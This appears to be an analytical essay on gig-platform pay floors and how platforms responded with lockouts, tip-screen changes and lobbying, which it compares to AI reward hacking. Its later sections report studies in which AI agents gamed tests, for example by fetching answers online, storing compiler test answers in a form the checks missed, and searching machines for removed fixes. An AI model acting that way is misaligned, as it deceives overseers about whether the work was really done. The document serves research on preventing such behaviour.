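A courier who gets a lower offer can't tell whether a manager changed the rate or a model did. Data requests like those in the British audit show what the company recorded about her trips, but not what the system was set to maximize or who set its limits. Even the trip records were incomplete, since Uber supplied no number linking payments to trips and its share of fares was missing for a year.

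An auditor would need the model's objective, the settings it could change, and a dated log of changes with the names of those who approved them. The company's own test results would help show whether employees had seen what the changes did and kept them. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors of language-model agents must look beyond the prompt and the model, because the same model can produce high or low prices depending on how the company uses it.

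The most informative test would be to rerun the system. Fish and colleagues could reset their market and change one thing at a time. With similar access, an auditor could give a platform's dispatch system the same day's orders twice, once with the pay floor and once without it. If the outputs differed and no employee had edited the settings, the software had learned the response. The system might need retraining under each condition, because some effects would appear only after it had trained on the new costs.

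If companies won't give that access, a regulator could still examine their data. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed statistical audit that uses data an algorithm already collects to check whether its behavior is plausibly non-collusive. More simply, New York's 2025 ride-hailing rule requires companies to report why they made a driver unavailable.

### Liability and AI

Whether people or software chose a response matters most in competition law. *Learning to Charge More* explains that American law on collusion requires an agreement between companies, and that the algorithmic pricing cases to reach US courts so far fit that requirement. If two models each settled on low pay without communicating, there might be no agreement to prove. Keppo and colleagues quote a Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

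Even when people make the decisions, similar behavior does not prove an agreement. Uber and Lyft both locked drivers out, but they faced the same formula. Uber Eats and DoorDash had the same deadline when they moved their tip prompts. Emails and meeting notes could show whether companies had coordinated, but a response learned by software might leave no such record.

Managers may still be responsible for a response that the software learned. In further tests with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected the agents' behavior. A company also makes a choice when it could give such an instruction but doesn't, or when it sees the results and keeps the system running.

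Whether software or managers chose the response matters less under a pay floor. A platform that pays below the minimum owes the difference whether a manager, a model or a bug caused the shortfall, though intent may affect the penalty.

The planned responses are good evidence that organizations look for the options a rule leaves open. They are much weaker evidence that a trained AI model would do so by itself, as in reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Uber's staff could read the TLC's rule and plan for the following March, while an ordinary pricing model reacts only to the results it is given. A language-model agent could also read the rule, so it is more like the managers in these cases.

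## How to write a pay rule that expects the platform to respond

A regulator can often predict a platform's response before a rule takes effect, whether managers or software choose that response. In June 2023, six months before New York City began enforcing its pay floor for couriers, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote that apps might change their customer screens in ways that reduced tips. It also calculated what couriers would earn without any tips.

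### Checking the city's forecast

In the department's main projection for 2025, couriers would earn $23.56 an hour from the apps and $9.41 in tips, and would keep $30.15 after $2.82 in expenses. Even without tips they would keep $20.74, well above the $14.18 they had been making with tips and before expenses, according to DCWP's *Delivery Worker Study November 2022* (2022).

These projections count an hour logged in to two apps as one hour, while the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's data for late 2024 count it as two. The table converts the main projection to the department's way of counting.

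| | Projected for 2025 | Recorded in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per logged-in hour | 1.94 | 2.53 |
| Utilization | about 60% | 83% |
| Platform pay per delivery | $10.29 | about $7.80 |
| Tips per delivery | $4.11 | $0.99 |
| Tips per logged-in hour | $7.97 | $2.50 |

The comparison is approximate, partly because the projection includes Relay and the later data don't. But tips per hour were less than a third of the main projection, so the no-tip case was closer to what happened.

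The department's forecast was further off on waiting time. It expected apps to save money by shortening trips, to about 18.6 minutes per delivery if utilization stayed at 60 percent. Trips took nearly 20 minutes, and workers made more deliveries per hour because they waited less. In the same document, the department told Uber Eats that an app wanting higher utilization could use the Standard Method, but none of its eight scenarios included a big app using that method.

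It also changed only one assumption at a time. One scenario removed tips and another raised deliveries to 2.64 an hour, but none did both, though the real outcome was close to that. Combining them in the department's published formulas raises the apps' gross margin from $725 million in the main case to about $909 million and cuts couriers' total net earnings from $2.3 billion to about $1.4 billion. Of the changes the apps controlled, this pair was the most profitable for them in the model, so the department should have planned for it.

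Uber Eats also told the department that apps were unlikely to reach even 1.94 deliveries an hour, and it tested cases in which a 1 percent price increase cut orders by as much as 3 percent. The department assumed a cut of 1 percent and projected 173 million deliveries in 2025. At that spring's pace of about 3.3 million a week, the yearly total would be 172 million. Lower tips offset most of the higher fees, so these figures aren't a clean test of how customers react to prices. But Uber's prediction about productivity was wrong, and the error would have supported a weaker rule.

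### One market under three pay floors

Suppose a platform has 100 couriers logged in and 200 deliveries an hour, each taking 18 minutes, so utilization is 60 percent. It pays $7.50 per delivery, and couriers average $15 an hour before tips. The city wants them to average $20. If nothing else changed, any of these floors would achieve that, at a cost to the platform of $2,000 an hour:

- $10 per task;
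- $20 divided by the previous year's utilization, for each hour of trip time ($33.33 at first);
- $20 for every logged-in hour.

Now suppose the platform needs at least 80 couriers to deliver the food on time and can combine 50 of the orders into 25 pairs. The number of orders stays the same, and for simplicity, pairing saves no trip time.

| Pay floor | Cheapest lawful response | Platform's cost per hour | Who bears it |
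|---|---|---|---|
| Per task | Pair orders, if a pair counts as one task | $1,750 | Couriers, who get one payment for two deliveries |
| Per trip hour, tied to utilization | Let only 80 couriers log in | $2,000 in the first year, then $1,600 | The 20 couriers shut out, and later the rest, whose trip rate falls |
| All logged-in hours | Let only 80 couriers log in | $1,600 immediately | The 20 couriers shut out |

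With 80 couriers, utilization rises to 75 percent. Under the floor tied to utilization, the remaining couriers make $25 an hour in the first year. The trip rate then drops to $26.67 an hour, and their pay falls to $20. The platform then pays the same as it would under the floor on all logged-in hours, but it has to wait a year for the savings. If the formula uses an industry average, as New York's ride-hailing rule did, each company also shares its savings with its rivals.

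None of these floors covers tips. Under all three, the platform could also move the tip prompt to make room for higher fees.

### Open or limited access

The per-task floor gives the platform no reason to turn couriers away. Suppose each order counts separately, so the platform pays the full $2,000, and couriers can earn $15 an hour elsewhere. If anyone can join, the number of couriers rises to 133, which brings hourly pay back down to $15 and utilization down to 45 percent. The platform's extra $500 an hour pays for 33 more hours of courier time, most of it waiting, from people who could have earned the same elsewhere.

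If the city chooses the hourly floor and the platform admits only 80 couriers, each of them gains $5 an hour, or $400 an hour in total. The other 20 lose nothing if they find work elsewhere at $15 an hour, but if they find none, they lose $300 an hour in total. Whether limited access is worth it therefore depends heavily on what other work those 20 could find.

*Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) simulated this choice for ride-hailing in Amsterdam. Its model has two competing platforms, 200 potential drivers and 2,000 potential passengers. Drivers could earn €12 an hour in another job. The table shows what happened when a pay floor guaranteed them the same amount.

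| | Drivers | Hourly earnings | Passengers | Average wait for a ride | Platform's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay floor | 85 | €12.50 | 866 | 3.5 minutes | €222 |
| Pay floor, open access | 166 | €12.20 | 1,322 | 2.4 minutes | −€620 |
| Pay floor, lockouts | 65 | €14.20 | 630 | 3.9 minutes | −€29 |

With open access, the number of drivers nearly doubled but their hourly earnings didn't rise, much as in Seattle. Lockouts raised earnings for the drivers who got in. But with the floor and lockouts, drivers as a group made about €920 an hour (the number of drivers times hourly earnings), less than the €1,060 they made with no floor.

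New York's couriers did better, since their combined earnings rose despite the log-in limits. The simulated losses depend heavily on the assumption that platforms using lockouts admit one driver for every ten passengers, and a real platform could set a looser limit.

### Setting the number

A company shouldn't be able to reduce what it owes by changing a figure used to calculate it. The TLC fixed its utilization rates in 2025 for this reason, but fixed rates go out of date.

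A regulator could instead keep updating the rate but count as idle time any period when an app refuses a driver's log-in. A lockout would then no longer raise utilization. Drivers could abuse this by trying to log in when they didn't intend to work, so the regulator would need to limit which attempts counted.

The floor should also be high enough to protect workers even if the platform responds in the way that hurts them most. The delivery apps wanted New York to count tips towards couriers' pay or to use the lower base rate for tipped workers. If the department had subtracted its projected $9.41 in tips from the floor, couriers would have been left with $11.33 an hour instead of $20.74 once tips disappeared. But if customers keep tipping, leaving tips out of the calculation makes them pay for a higher floor than couriers need to reach the target.

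The department was less cautious about multi-apping. It decided that couriers should get $23.56 for each real hour of work, then cut the rate to $19.96 because a courier on two apps could collect it twice for the same hour. But it recognized that the rule might reduce multi-apping. A courier who now uses one app at a time gets only $19.96, or $17.14 after expenses if nobody tips. (These are 2025 figures before inflation.) The rule required a review of the deduction in 2024, but the rates since then seem to have risen only with inflation. A safer rule would not have deducted anything for multi-apping, because the rule itself was likely to change that habit.

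### Records, screens and log-ins

The department requires apps to record every offer and every period of trip and on-call time. When an app deactivates a courier, it must also record the reason and whether the process was automatic or manual.

But after the companies objected to the record-keeping rules, the department exempted log-ins that didn't lead to a trip or on-call time. So an app may not have to record that a courier tried to start work and couldn't, unless the attempt counts as a temporary deactivation. Without those records, the city can't count the people its pay floor has left out. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission closed the same gap for ride-hailing in 2025.

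The delivery companies said the reporting requirements were burdensome and threatened trade secrets and workers' privacy. The department replied that no workers or worker groups had raised the privacy concern. The department had also agreed to keep the apps' figures for trip time per delivery confidential, which limited its own forecast.

Rules about what the app shows customers can matter as much as the pay rate. An and colleagues found that total monthly base pay rose for the busiest Seattle couriers, but lower tips canceled the gain. They calculated that monthly earnings would have risen if tips per delivery had stayed the same. That estimate may be too optimistic, since better-paid deliveries could have attracted even more couriers.

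New York's tipping laws list what the tipping screen must include. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection notes that they don't require apps to restore the designs they still use outside the city. A parity rule would require this by making a platform show New Yorkers the same tipping options as its other customers. It would be shorter than a list of required buttons and harder to get around. A company would probably sue, and it might argue that higher fees in the city justify a different screen.

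The city could also limit access itself instead of leaving it to the apps. A public cap, with places assigned by waitlist or lottery, would let couriers see the rules and appeal. Cities have long limited taxi licenses in a similar way. Officials would then be responsible for turning people away, and established couriers would have an interest in keeping newcomers out. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest the milder step of limiting how long lockouts can last.

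### Scheduled revisions or employment

No regulator will foresee every response, so a rule needs a way to change. New York collected monthly data and scheduled a September 2024 review of its courier rate and the utilization figures. It also phased in the rate, from 90 percent of the full amount in 2023 to 100 percent in 2025, which gave apps time to adjust but meant lower pay for couriers in the first two years.

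Automatic revisions are quick, but a company can plan around them, as Uber and Lyft did with the 53 percent threshold. A new rulemaking is harder to manipulate but much slower. The TLC's 2025 rule took effect seven months after the agency proposed it and more than a year after the lockouts began. A sensible compromise would be to collect data continuously and set a deadline for the regulator to respond, without fixing the response in advance.

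Making couriers employees would give them a right to the minimum wage and protections that a pay floor doesn't provide. The department estimated that pay and benefits for employed couriers would have been worth at least $23.21 an hour in 2025, slightly less than the $23.56 under the pay floor. But employed couriers would have kept the whole amount, because the apps would have covered their expenses. Platforms would still adapt, though. As employers, they would have the same reason to limit paid waiting time, and platforms in Spain and Germany have used new app designs and fleet companies to avoid employing couriers themselves.

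### The case against pay floors

Some economists would leave more of this to the platforms. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, studied a guarantee that Lyft introduced voluntarily in February 2024. Lyft promised drivers at least 70 percent of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. It also began showing drivers how much the passenger paid for each ride and how much Lyft kept. The guarantee started in large markets, including Los Angeles, and went nationwide three months later.

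Li and colleagues used data on about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighboring markets. They compared drivers covered by the guarantee with similar drivers who weren't yet covered, and in some tests with the same drivers a year earlier. Depending on the method, weekly hours rose by 9 to 33 percent and hourly earnings rose by 18 to more than 70 percent. Lyft also made more per hour from these drivers. The economists conclude that such guarantees could be a "viable substitute" for minimum pay laws.

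The study doesn't support that conclusion well. It counts a driver's hours only from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger, so it can't show whether pay rose once waiting is included. It also appears to record hourly earnings of zero for weeks without driving, which would make someone who drove in more weeks seem to earn more per hour. And drivers came under the guarantee only by completing a ride in Los Angeles, so every covered driver was active that week, while many drivers in the comparison group may not have been. The economists weighted and restricted their samples to make the groups more alike. The smallest estimates, which come from the comparison with the previous year, are probably the most credible.

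The guarantee may also have mattered less than the headline results suggest. Drivers who had already received more than 70 percent in every earlier week increased their hours by 31 percent, compared with 42 percent for the others. Lyft's promise gave the first group little extra money, so seeing each fare may have encouraged them to work more, or the method may have exaggerated the effect.

Proposition 22's pay floor already covered Los Angeles drivers, so the study tested a company promise on top of a legal minimum. Lyft's guarantee also leaves the risk of a quiet day with the driver. She gets at least $14 for an hour with one $20 ride but nothing for an hour without rides. Still, showing drivers the full fare costs little, and a city could require it alongside a pay floor.

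Economic models of minimum pay in ride-hailing also produce conflicting results. Ghasemi and colleagues cite a model by Gurvich and others in which a minimum wage leads the platform to restrict drivers at certain times, which may leave society worse off. Zhang and Nie model competing platforms and find that a minimum wage can prevent destructive price wars and benefit passengers, drivers and platforms.

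An experiment described by An and colleagues gives critics stronger evidence. In 2025, the economist John Horton published results from an online labor market that had imposed minimum hourly wages on randomly chosen job postings. Employers became pickier about whom they hired, and workers spent fewer hours on each task, which offset most of the wage increase. Random assignment makes it unlikely that something else caused these changes, but the result may not apply to food delivery, where customers have less control than freelancers' clients over who does the job and how long it lasts.

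Longer rules also put a burden on officials and small platforms. New York's 2023 notice on courier pay is 34 pages long, including its explanations, and the city has since added laws on tips and grocery apps. Officials have to check compliance with all of it. *NYC Labor Complaints Surge 260% as Delivery Workers Lead Fight* (Khafagy, 2024) reports that worker complaints to the department rose from 439 to 1,581 in a year, partly because of delivery workers. Some of that increase may have come from more couriers knowing they had rights. Small platforms can't spread the cost of lawyers and engineers over millions of orders as large ones can.

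The most useful clauses to add are probably those that remove the platform's reward for a harmful response, as the TLC's fixed utilization rate does, because they work even without inspections. A ban on a particular screen or lockout needs constant checking, and the platform can still look for another way to get the same savings.

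## What the cases imply for constraining AI systems

AI safety researchers have long argued that if people ban one harmful option, a capable AI will tend to find a similar one they forgot to ban. The platform cases partially test this idea, because governments kept restricting particular practices while the companies' aim stayed much the same. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 test the idea directly on AI models.

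### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, set out the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Suppose a system scores every option it knows of and picks the one with the highest score. If its designers penalize that option but leave the rest of the scoring unchanged, the system picks the best remaining option. The new choice will probably resemble the old one, because whatever made the first option score well usually makes similar options score well too.

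Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a 100-point penalty for heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They ban the known drugs, and it starts researching a new one. They ban it from drugging anyone by force, and it considers paying humans to do it, then advertising heroin to volunteers. Eventually it is too capable for the programmers to edit, and it finds a way to make human brains produce the opiates themselves.

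If heroin is worth 100 points, cocaine 98 and jokes 5, the first penalty lowers the system's score by only 2 points, because the system switches from heroin to cocaine. The designers have changed what it does but hardly reduced how well it achieves the goal they gave it.

The argument depends on three assumptions:

- the system chooses options by their results, so a second route to the same result is attractive for the same reason as the first;
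- the domain is too rich for designers to list every neighboring option, as they could in tic-tac-toe;
- the designers can't state exactly what they value. Chess programmers can define a win, so they don't have to ban bad moves one at a time.

Yudkowsky would rather let an AI act only within categories that people have approved than let it do anything they haven't banned. New York's 2025 ride-hailing rule takes the same approach on a small scale by listing the only reasons a company may cut off an available driver.

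A commenter on the entry objected that the argument only rules out a bad design, because no sensible designer would build an AI to maximize a simple goal and then patch it with penalties. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options anyway. Whoever is right about AI, a city government can't redesign a company's goal, so it has to rely mostly on penalties and restrictions.

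*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a later reply, asks whether an AI could learn the missing bans from enough examples without simply learning to manipulate the people who supply the examples. A comment on it describes an early case, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame and several times found a nearby alternative after the rules changed.

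### Nine responses compared

The table applies the argument to the main cases. "Unclear" means that there is no good evidence of a forecast.

| What the rule restricted | What the platform did | Same goal? | Size of the change | Foreseen? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilization, New York ride-hailing | Locked drivers out | Yes, a lower pay floor | Small in the app, large for drivers | Yes, after the 2019 lockouts | 2019 to 2020, then at least five months in 2024 |
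| Unpaid waiting, New York delivery | Capped log-ins | Yes, lower labor costs | Moderate | Yes, platforms and couriers warned of it | Since December 2023 |
| Low platform pay, New York delivery | Moved the tip prompt | Indirectly, by making room for fees | Small, one screen | Yes, by the city | Almost 26 months |
| Late tip prompts, New York delivery | Restored the prompt, at times with low default tips | Probably | Very small | Unclear | Seen in the first half of 2026 |
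| Low base pay, Seattle delivery | Added fees of about $5, and two companies moved the tip prompt | Yes, plus pressure on the council | Small | Unclear | Fees since January 2024 |
| Low trip pay, Minneapolis | Threatened to leave, and got a weaker state law | Yes | Large if carried out | Yes, after similar threats in 2023 | The state law remains |
| Contractor status, California | Uber rebuilt its app | Yes, keeping contractors | Large | Unclear | About 17 months |
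| Self-employed couriers, Spain | Glovo rebuilt its app | Yes, keeping contractors | Large | Partly, since the law allowed rebuttal | About 41 months |
| Worker status, United Kingdom | Deliveroo rewrote its contract | Yes, keeping contractors | Small in the app | Unclear | Since May 2017 |

The cases fit the argument best on goals, since in nearly all of them the platform's response served the same purpose as the restricted practice. They fit less well on nearness, since Uber and Glovo spent months rebuilding their apps.

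By this argument, a company or AI system will choose the best option still allowed, which is close to the banned one only if close substitutes work almost as well. New York's ride-hailing formula used a single number with a threshold, so the companies could gain a lot by moving that number slightly. Courts deciding worker status looked at many facts about the working relationship, so a small change to the app helped the companies much less. The type of rule therefore seems to affect how much a company has to change to get around it.

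Officials or companies had foreseen at least five of the nine responses. Yudkowsky's argument is about designers who can't list all the nearby options. Regulators could often list them, but they wanted to leave companies some flexibility, lacked the power to act, or feared a worse result, so better forecasting alone would not have solved their problem.

New York's tip screens come closest to the repeated patching Yudkowsky describes, because two platforms changed the same screen after the pay floor and again after the tipping laws. Even so, the tipping laws, which were the second patch, recovered a good part of the lost tips.

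### What does not fit

Grubhub kept its tip prompt at checkout in Seattle, even though it faced the same pay floor as Uber Eats and could have changed its screens in the same way.

Just Eat, which relied less on its own couriers, hired them as employees in Spain, while Glovo kept most of its couriers self-employed under the same law. Knowing the rule and the profit motive therefore isn't enough to predict how a company will respond.

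Glovo eventually gave in just before its chief executive was due to testify in a criminal case, which suggests that personal liability mattered as well as the fines. Yudkowsky's AI has no equivalent of a chief executive who could go to prison.

Companies also attacked the rules themselves. Uber and Lyft got Minnesota to override Minneapolis's rule, the gig companies paid for a ballot measure in California, and the delivery apps sued New York before its pay floor took effect. These responses are more like an AI changing how its designers score it, or preventing them from adding the next penalty, than like an AI moving to a neighboring option.

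The cases also can't show how often platforms change their apps to get around the rules, because they are a skewed sample. Journalists investigate lockouts and courts publish disputes, but a company that simply pays the new minimum is less likely to appear in news reports or court records.

The rules gave platforms a reason to shorten deliveries and promote shared rides in New York, and to bundle more orders in Seattle, but none of these things happened. An account that includes only the lockouts and tip screens makes platforms look more thorough in searching for loopholes than they were. Looking for options that platforms could have taken but didn't partly guards against this mistake.

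### What AI models do after a patch

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping causes of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way. The score may measure the wrong thing, and then designers need to change what they reward. Or the score may be reasonable but the environment has a loophole, which they need to close.

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding tasks. A model is given a real software project with a known bug and is rewarded if its fix passes hidden tests. Programmers have usually fixed the bug already, so the model may be able to find their fix and copy it.

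*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, describes 305 fixes that developers made during training to close such workarounds, across 114 code repositories for their training environments. In one set of coding tasks, they removed the later project history that contained the answers. An audit after that fix found that agents got the answer from the internet instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

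Another task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The developers had changed names and spacing in the test programs to catch agents that simply stored the answers. One agent stored them in a form that these changes didn't affect and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. Rewriting the test programs more thoroughly made the stored answers fail 98.6 percent of the time. The agent's method closely matches the nearest unblocked strategy, since it still stored answers and changed only the detail that the check relied on.

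Models also search for existing answers when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult repair tasks, with three runs of each. The models had no internet access, and Gui had removed the finished repairs from the project history. Nearly every model tried to find them. Some searched the history first, then the project's internal storage, and then the rest of the machine. These attempts were more common on harder tasks.

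Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui counted as cheating, so training a capable coding model doesn't inevitably produce the behavior. Some of the searches Gui did count could have been ordinary engineering, such as looking through installed files.

Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. If so, the shortcut may be more like a habit than a fresh search for the best option. That would matter for the analogy, because developers could remove a habit by training on cleaner environments, while a system that chooses actions by their results would keep looking for new routes. The evidence is mixed. The models tried one route after another as each failed, which looks like search, but different models used similar sequences of commands, which looks more like habit.

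### Patches that worked

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared two remedies for shortcut-taking in three open models. In standard tests on two coding benchmarks, the models attempted shortcuts in 55.5 to 90.1 percent of runs. Blocking the internet did not curb the attempts. Telling the models to construct their own solutions reduced the rate to between 0.9 and 14.2 percent and preserved their core performance. For these models, an instruction about the purpose of the task worked much better than blocking one way to take shortcuts.

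Closing several routes to exploits at once can also work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multistep tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. A hardened version of the tasks had stricter grading, checks on each step, randomized intermediate outputs and less access to files. These changes reduced the share of runs with exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed (83.2 against 82.8 percent). The combination worked much better than any single measure, the best of which cut exploits by 41.5 percent.

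This is good evidence against the idea that every patch moves the problem elsewhere. But Thaman tested finished models, which could not learn from repeated attempts in the hardened version. The *Avalon-M1* agents were still in training, so any new workaround that earned reward could become more common. Exploits also increased when Thaman made the honest work harder without adding new shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. Sonnet's increase, taken alone, could be due to chance, but no model's rate fell.

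Penalties during training can reduce a model's tendency to hack. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for detected hacking also lowered hacking on tasks outside the training set. As the penalty increased, the rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one coding test and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. The model was small and the penalty depended on detecting the hack, so the result may not hold for larger models that hack in subtler ways.

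Developers can also search for exploits before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes an agent assigned to attack the training environments. The developers kept fixing the environments until the agent could no longer find an exploit. *Avalon-M1* reports that 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, about a fifth, still contained the solution, although these may not have been the versions the agent had checked. A failed search is some evidence that an environment is secure, but how much depends on how good the searcher is.

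### AI that searches for legal loopholes

Coding tests have narrow rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) came closer to the platform cases by building 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 drawn from real regulations with known loopholes, such as rules on drug patents and airline tickets. They removed the amendments that had closed these loopholes and tested whether a model would find the loopholes again.

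The model was given the rules and the scoring system and proposed a strategy, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the result and scored it. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system wrote a rule to close it for the next round. Strategies that broke the new rules earned nothing, and those that beat the previous best score earned extra.

During training, the model recovered 61.25 percent of the historical amendments. In the drug patent case, the first loophole it found matched one that Congress closed in 2003, the next matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones matched bills that have not passed. Some of this history may have been in the model's original training data, so these matches are weaker evidence of skill than they seem.

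The model had much of the ability before the new training. Sampling many answers from the untrained model, with no feedback, recovered 53.75 percent. On the invented rule systems, the trained model did no better than the best alternative method. The experiment shows that rewards can draw out loophole strategies that nobody asked for, but training added only modestly to what the model could already do.

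The penalty results are more useful for the comparison with regulation. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many. In five longer runs of 100 rounds, it kept finding loopholes after earlier ones had closed, including 65 for airline tickets and 12 for basketball salary caps. Some later strategies used the same mechanism as before, described in the language of the new rules.

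But the best scores usually came early in those runs, and by the last round, no strategy passed in four of the five rule systems. The patches therefore seem to have reduced what the model could gain, even though new loopholes kept appearing. The model kept finding them partly because the design rewarded it for finding something better under a growing list of bans. Real officials would write different patches, and the simulation left out courts, investigators and public anger.

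Tax law provides more examples. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether language models could check, complete and invent strategies for reducing US taxes. One model found a strategy that appeared to be new. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) presents a prototype that, in a case study, exposed a loophole, but translating legal rules into formal ones was still a bottleneck.

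Governments could also use AI models to look for loopholes in a rule before adopting it. With a model, New York officials might have found that delivery apps could profit by both asking for tips later and keeping fewer couriers waiting for orders, a combination the city's projections left out. Officials would still need to judge which of the suggested loopholes were legal and plausible.

### How far the analogy goes

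Platforms resemble Yudkowsky's AI in three ways. They still had an interest in low labor costs after each new rule, the rules covered only part of what the platforms could change, and regulators often learned of the changes late. New York, for example, had no public count of lockouts until reporters collected thousands of drivers' screenshots.

An AI model in training also generally lacks some of the reasons a company has to avoid loopholes. A company's lawyers can predict how a judge will read a rule's purpose, and may advise against an option that the rule's text seems to allow. Its owners may worry about reputation, and governments can fine it. On the other hand, a company can try to escape a restriction by lobbying for a different rule, which a model in training generally can't do.

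The most important difference between fining a company and training an AI is that training may change the AI's goal. A fine makes one practice more expensive, but the company still seeks profit. A training penalty changes the model, and the *Countdown-Code* results suggest that it can make the model less likely to cheat on other tasks too. But a penalty can also train the wrong behavior. Google reported in October 2026 that penalizing openly stated shortcuts had made them less visible.

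AI developers can also observe and correct their systems much faster than a city can regulate a company. The *Avalon-M1* developers audited their training runs every one to three days, while New York's lockout rule took effect more than a year after the 2024 lockouts began. This advantage shrinks once a model is deployed and its developer no longer sees everything it does.

### Incomplete contracts

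Economists have studied a similar problem in agreements between people. A contract is incomplete if it leaves out what each side should do in some situations, as nearly all contracts do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares these gaps to the difference between the reward that designers specify for an AI and what they want.

A complete contract for an AI would have to define the right action and reward for every situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is impossible in practice because there are too many possible outcomes. People can use incomplete contracts because courts, shared norms and other outside structures fill in much of what the text leaves out. The 2018 paper therefore proposes research on AI that can connect an instruction to the norms around it, as people do.

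Pay formulas and tests of worker status show how much the design of outside rules matters. New York's ride-hailing pay formula did not mention log-ins, and its text gave the city no way to treat a lockout as idle time. California's broader test let courts look past Uber's new features and ask whether drivers were still doing the company's usual work.

Broad tests have their own problems. Spanish courts still disagree about Glovo, and British judges gave great weight to a substitution clause that few Deliveroo riders used. An AI that follows the purpose of its instructions would need to know whose reading of that purpose to follow. Still, Ludwig and colleagues' test of a simple instruction suggests that current models can sometimes use a stated purpose to fill a gap in the rules.

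### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces most of these people, companies and governments will have less reason to serve the public.

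AI systems may also be better at pursuing profits or other rewards that already lead to harm. The damage can then spread, because a company can use its wealth to influence laws and culture, and the new laws can make it richer. In the worst case, people could no longer have enough resources to protect themselves. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each company or government could adopt AI just to keep up with its rivals.

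The platform cases illustrate one step in this argument, the use of economic power to change the rules. In Minneapolis the companies used riders' dependence on their apps, and in California they used campaign money. They didn't need advanced AI or a secret plan to do this.

The cases can't show what happens when companies stop needing human labor. Uber and Glovo still depended on people to drive and deliver, which gave those workers some influence. After couriers protested in Barcelona, Glovo raised its lowest pay multiplier. Governments also won some disputes. For example, New York raised couriers' hourly earnings and made DoorDash pay for missing wages.

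*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A few years of disputes over app settings can't test that assumption or show that a loss of control would be permanent. Cities where driverless cars replace most ride-hailing drivers would provide better evidence, because the companies would no longer need the drivers' cooperation.
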